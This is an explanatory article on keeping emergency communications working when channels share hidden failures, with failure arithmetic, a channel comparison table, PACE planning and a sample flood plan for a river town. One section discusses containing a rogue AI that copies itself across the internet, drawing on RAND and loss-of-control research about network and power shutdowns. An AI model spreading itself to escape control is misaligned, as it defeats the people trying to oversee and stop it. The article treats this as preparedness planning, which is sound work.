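- Proof of who is speaking: If the sheriff emails everyone this week's radio password, anyone who controls the email can pretend to be the sheriff on the radio.

Buying from different makers removes only some of the overlap. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists four things that can make similar parts fail together: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Its analysts usually group emergency generators from different makers together, because the generators probably still share their surroundings and maintenance.

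### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Engineers often use a simple formula for common-cause failure, the beta factor model. Suppose each of two channels fails with probability q when someone needs it, and a share b of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then about

bq + ((1 − b)q)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both channels, and the second is the chance that separate faults coincide. If q is 0.1 and b is 0.2, both channels fail 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. The shared cause accounts for about three-quarters of the 2.6 percent.

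Adding a third channel with the same weakness barely helps, lowering the risk only to 2.1 percent. A messenger who gets through just half the time but relies on nothing the first two channels use would lower it to 1.3 percent. An unreliable channel can be a better backup than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons.

These values are only examples. The NRC considers the model useful when information about shared failures is limited, as it is for a small town's phones and radios. A town could estimate b roughly from its own records. If 4 of its last 20 phone outages also took out the radio, b is about 0.2.

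It also matters which channels still work. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, point out that two systems with the same number of broken parts can differ sharply in how much useful life they have left. If a town has only two channels left, email and internet calling, a single cut cable may take out both, so it is in a worse position than a town left with email and someone to carry messages.

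The formula assumes that people use the second channel whenever the first one fails, but with quiet degradation they wouldn't know to switch. Suppose two independent channels each fail 10 percent of the time, and half of the first channel's failures go unnoticed. If people turn to the second channel only when they notice a problem, 5.5 percent of messages are lost (0.05 + 0.05 × 0.1). If they send every urgent message through both channels from the start, 1 percent are lost. A town should therefore use its separate channel routinely, not only when the main one breaks.

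### Nine channels compared

The entries on proof of origin and hidden dependencies are mostly judgments based on how each channel works.

| Channel | Reach | Capacity | Can people reply? | Proof of origin | Hidden dependencies | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast | Compatible phones with a mobile signal | A few lines | No | Strong; the system checks the agency | Masts, the core network, phone software | Worked in AT&T's 2024 outage; failed in Rogers' 2022 outage |
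| Broadcast and weather radio | A region, if sets are on | Minutes of speech | No | A familiar station | Transmitter power; the link from officials to the station | Informed many people in the 2025 Iberian blackout |
| Sirens | People within earshot, mostly outdoors | One signal | No | Weak if others can copy the control signal | Batteries, control system, public knowledge of the signal | Stayed silent in Maui's 2023 wildfire |
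| Priority phone service | Enrolled officials | Ordinary calls | Yes | A known number and voice | The public phone network | Of little use where Hurricane Helene had silenced the masts in 2024 |
| Dedicated emergency radio | Responders with radios | One speaker at a time on each channel | Yes | Registered radios and call signs | Tower power, fuel, links between towers | Damaged and short of fuel after Helene |
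| Amateur radio | Licensed volunteers | Short spoken or typed messages | Yes | Call signs, which are easy to imitate | Repeaters, batteries, conditions in the upper atmosphere | Helped restore communications in Colombia in 2026 |
| Satellite phone | Anyone who has one and a view of the sky | Calls and short texts | Yes | A known number and voice | Ground stations and their power | A 2022 cyberattack disrupted Viasat's satellite internet service |
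| Mesh network between phones | Nearby phones with the same app | Short texts | Yes | Depends on the app | Charged phones, enough users, the app itself | Hong Kong protesters used one in 2019; little record in disasters |
| Messenger on foot | A few places at a time | A written page | Yes, on the way back | A familiar face | Passable roads and available people | Officials went door to door after losing CodeRED in 2025 |

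Cell broadcast is probably the best way to wake a whole town, but a phone can seem to work normally and still miss the alert. Some Australians missed a national test in July 2026 because their phones were using Wi-Fi calling without a mobile signal. Mitchell (2026), in *Australia warning test shows Cell Broadcast blind spot*, explains that such a phone can make calls and send texts but can't receive a cell broadcast. According to 4BC's *Missed today's emergency test?*, the technology commentator Leigh Stark tested 28 devices, and 19 of them received nothing. One person's devices are a poor sample of the country's phones, but testing them was a simple way to catch a failure that most owners would not have noticed.

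Phones can also receive too many alerts. *CRTC Demands Answers From Bell, Rogers, Telus Over Emergency Alert Spam* (Blake, 2026) reports that people across Manitoba received a large number of alerts during a severe storm that summer, and that the Canadian regulator has asked the phone companies why. In November, the head of a company that makes Doro phones and phone watches said that Finland had sent too many warnings too quickly, according to *Kaatuneet puhelimet* ("Crashed phones"; Cedar News, 2026).

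Radio doesn't need a mobile signal, but fewer people now have a radio switched on. In *Didn't Get Tuesday’s FEMA Emergency Alert Test?*, Griffiths (2026) explains that many Americans missed a national alert test on November 17 because it went only to television and radio. Griffiths asks whether such a system can reach people who stream their news.

Responders have more options, but several depend on the same masts, fuel and roads. Sledjeski and Bristow report that Hurricane Helene knocked out 74 percent of cell sites in western North Carolina, and 90 percent in some counties. The state's emergency radio network, which was the backup, lost power in places, and debris on the roads kept crews from refueling all the generators at its towers.

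American officials can enroll in free services that give their calls priority when networks are congested, according to a CISA column in The Gazette, but these services can't restore a failed cell mast. Satellite phones don't need masts, but their calls usually pass through ground stations that need electricity and ordinary cables. Many users switching at once may also overload the satellites.

Amateur radio has fewer dependencies, but natural conditions can limit its reach. ARRL's *Radio Amateurs Prepare for Hurricane Isaias* (2026) reports that as the storm approached Florida in October 2026, a volunteer radio network had to use two frequency bands because signals had been traveling poorly on its usual one. During the storm, volunteers linked an evacuation shelter to a county's emergency center and stood ready in case the phones failed, according to ARRL's *Florida Hams Provide Communications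 Support During Hurricane Isaias* (2026). ARRL promotes amateur radio, so its news pages are better evidence of what volunteers can do than of how often they are needed.

Independent Australia's *AusAlert test exposes the need for a fully integrated national warning system* argued for joining several channels into one system. An official could then save time by writing a warning once and sending it everywhere. But if every channel depends on the same software, a fault there can stop warnings on all of them. At least one siren or radio station should be able to receive the order without going through that software.

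### What does the guidance ask for?

American guidance on backup communications often recommends a four-level plan called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). The US military developed the method. In an example from Domestic Preparedness, an agency uses its everyday radio first, then a different radio system, then satellite phones, and finally a runner.

CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) says that a plan should never use the same path twice. Email, Facebook and texting count as one level if they all depend on the same phone's data connection. The plan also needs enough equipment and trained people at both ends, enough capacity, and a clear trigger for switching to the next level.

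Messages usually get slower and shorter as an agency moves down the levels. Asking "Which bridge?" takes seconds by phone but might take an hour if a runner has to carry the question back. CISA therefore recommends standard forms that collect all the necessary details the first time.

Many organizations seem to have a plan but little practice with it. In an exercise MITRE ran in 2024 for more than 200 people from 70 organizations, most participants acknowledged that their organizations rarely practiced backup communications or allowed enough time for training. Many emergency managers and utility staff weren't sure that their printed contact lists were complete or current, and some no longer kept paper copies. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend short weekly drills for every shift.

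Other guidance covers parts of the same job:

- A worksheet from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, PNNL, tells organizations to keep an offline contact list and print it regularly.
- The State of Indiana's *Communications PACE Planning* is a template that agencies can fill in.
- Executive Gov describes a paper by SAFECOM, a group within CISA, on planning for problems with networks and services that agencies don't own.
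- CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* wants a physical operations center where federal, state and local officials could talk face to face.

For households, the US government's Ready campaign recommends a battery-powered or hand-cranked radio and a weather radio that sounds an alarm.

CISA's guide tells agencies to switch channels once they have confirmed that the current one has failed, so an agency would stay on its first channel if that channel degraded unnoticed. Sledjeski and Bristow come closer to a solution. They suggest that a site take an agreed step, without waiting for orders, if it hasn't heard from its control center within a set number of hours.

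Agreed triggers also reduce argument during a crisis. In the European exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks, Shamir and colleagues found that officials without clear thresholds spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

### When responders cut the network themselves

If a rogue AI were copying itself across the internet, governments might try to stop it by shutting the internet down. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) doubts that anyone could do this completely.

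One approach is to disable the internet's address system, which depends on 13 root servers. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. But local copies of the addresses would keep many lookups working for up to about a day, and a capable AI might not need the system. Another approach is to disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables, which would probably disrupt most traffic but leave satellites and private links working.

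A partial shutdown of the internet could hurt the responders more than the AI. The AI might find a route through the remaining links, while a county emergency office would lose its email, its maps and perhaps its phones. Vermeer points out that public safety, traffic control and the military all rely on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

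*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts containment measures into three classes. The mildest affect at most one data center, the middle class includes shutting down networks, and the most extreme includes shutting down the power supply. The measures could last a long time, because lifting them before anyone has removed the AI would bring back the original danger.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if society can survive one, and names food, medicine and power as priorities. Responders' communication channels belong on that list, because food deliveries would be hard to organize if the people running the trucks, warehouses and roads couldn't reach one another.

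The paper also raises the possibility of a standing order to shut down critical infrastructure if nobody can reach the people who control it. Such an order would be dangerous if the person following it relied on one channel, because a broken phone line or a mediator that blocked messages could look like the collapse of the government. Silence on a single channel that fails 10 percent of the time is weak evidence of a collapse, but three fully independent channels with that failure rate would all go silent by chance only 0.1 percent of the time.

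Before authorizing a shutdown, a government would need to know which of its channels would still work. Battery-powered radios, human messengers and locally controlled sirens should work without the internet. Cell broadcast might not, since officials usually send alerts to the phone companies over data networks. If the power also goes out, any channel that needs a tower will work only until the tower's batteries or fuel run out. Responders could prepare by agreeing on radio frequencies and listening times, printing instructions for the first day, and working a normal shift with the internet switched off.

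### A plan for one town

A hypothetical river town has 1,200 households, a summer camp upstream, a volunteer fire station, two dispatchers on duty at night and an emergency coordinator who sleeps at home. The town keeps its phones, email and AI tools, and also gives the camp, the fire station and the coordinator battery-powered radios that can reach the dispatchers without a repeater.

| Message | From and to | Channels used together | If nobody answers |
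|---|---|---|---|
| The river is rising fast | Camp to dispatcher | Phone and radio | After 3 minutes, someone drives to the fire station |
| Danger is likely | Dispatcher to coordinator | Phone and bedside radio | After 5 minutes, a deputy knocks on the door |
| Does the radar agree? | Coordinator and weather office | Phone and amateur radio | After 10 minutes, the coordinator decides without it |
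| Move to high ground | Coordinator to camp and fire station | Phone and radio | The camp moves after two missed radio checks |
| Move to high ground | Coordinator to everyone | Cell broadcast, siren and street wardens | Wardens start when they hear the siren |
| Correction or all clear | Coordinator to everyone | Cell broadcast, local radio and the same wardens | Wardens return to every door |

If nobody has reached the coordinator after ten minutes, the fire chief can order the warning. Without this rule, a sleeping official could still delay the warning, however many radios the town buys.

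Messages to the public use plain words, and the siren means only "go to high ground." During the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, on Maui, officials didn't sound the sirens. The county's emergency chief later said that people might have taken them for a tsunami warning and gone uphill, toward the fire. This town would need a different signal for a wildfire.

Codes are only for proving who is speaking. Each radio has a printed sheet of numbered words. The person receiving an order picks a number, the sender reads out the matching word, and both cross it off, because anyone listening could try to reuse it. If the words come from a list of 1,000, a stranger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the right one. Couriers deliver new sheets by hand.

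If a message comes with the wrong word, the camp's response depends on what the message says. If it is an order to evacuate, the camp wakes the children and checks by phone, because a false alarm would only mean a bad night's sleep. If it is the all clear, the camp ignores it and stays where it is.

During a flood warning, the dispatcher calls the camp by radio every 15 minutes, or 20 times in five hours. If each check has a 2 percent chance of failing for a trivial reason, such as a flat battery, the chance of at least one failure is 33 percent. Moving the children after one missed check would cause many false alarms. Waiting for a second miss in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to less than 1 percent, but delays the move by 15 minutes. A storm that blocks the radio for an hour would still trigger a move, but moving is probably right in such a storm.

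The town recruits 60 street wardens, divides them into 30 pairs, and assigns 40 households to each pair. At a minute a door, two people finish in 20 minutes. If each warden is away one night in five, both members of a pair are away 4 percent of the time. The town shouldn't pair married couples, because they usually go on vacation together.

The town rehearses on a fixed schedule:

- Every week, the dispatcher holds a ten-minute radio roll call, with a different shift each time. Everyone also receives a short test message by email and reports over the radio what their AI summary said.
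- Every month, a clerk prints new contact lists and code sheets.
- Every three months, the emergency staff work for an evening without phones or internet.
- Once a year, before flood season, the whole town practices, including the wardens and the siren.

Most plans lack the weekly comparison, which gives the town a chance to notice an AI fault while the email still seems to work.

### Cost, forgery and people left out

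If 12 people take part, the weekly roll call takes 104 hours of their time a year. Most towns can spare that, but in a room with two dispatchers, someone has to cover the phones during the call. The larger risk is that people stop taking part after several quiet years.

Amateur radio operators maintain their skills partly by making practice a social event. *When phones fail* (Makinen, 2026) describes an annual event at which a California club practiced communicating without cell service, the internet or the power grid. Volunteer operators can also help in smaller emergencies. After a Wisconsin tornado in July 2026, three joined damage-assessment teams, which used amateur radio to stay in touch with their coordination center (ARRL, *Amateur Radio Supports Wisconsin Tornado Recovery*, 2026).

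A channel without AI filters also lets fake messages through. In April 2017, someone used a radio signal to set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens late at night. AI can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording, so recognizing the sheriff's voice over the radio is no longer good proof of who is speaking. The code sheets help responders check, but residents don't have them. The plan should make sure residents get a second sign that a warning is real, such as a warden at the door.

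Each channel leaves somebody out. Deaf people can't hear a siren, visitors may not know what it means, and a runner can't reach a cabin beyond a washed-out road. Cell broadcast costs recipients little. Mexico's phone alerts need neither internet access nor prepaid credit (LatinAmerican Post, *Mexico Puts Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket Without Charging for the Lifeline*, 2026), but they still need a compatible phone that is switched on.

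Removing AI altogether would leave out more people, because many depend on it for translation. A town can have its most likely warnings translated in advance, ask a fluent speaker to check them, and keep them at the fire station as printed cards and recordings. A Spanish recording can cover instructions such as going to high ground, but not news such as which bridge washed out ten minutes ago. The town needs a bilingual warden on the radio or AI translation for those updates, and preferably both.
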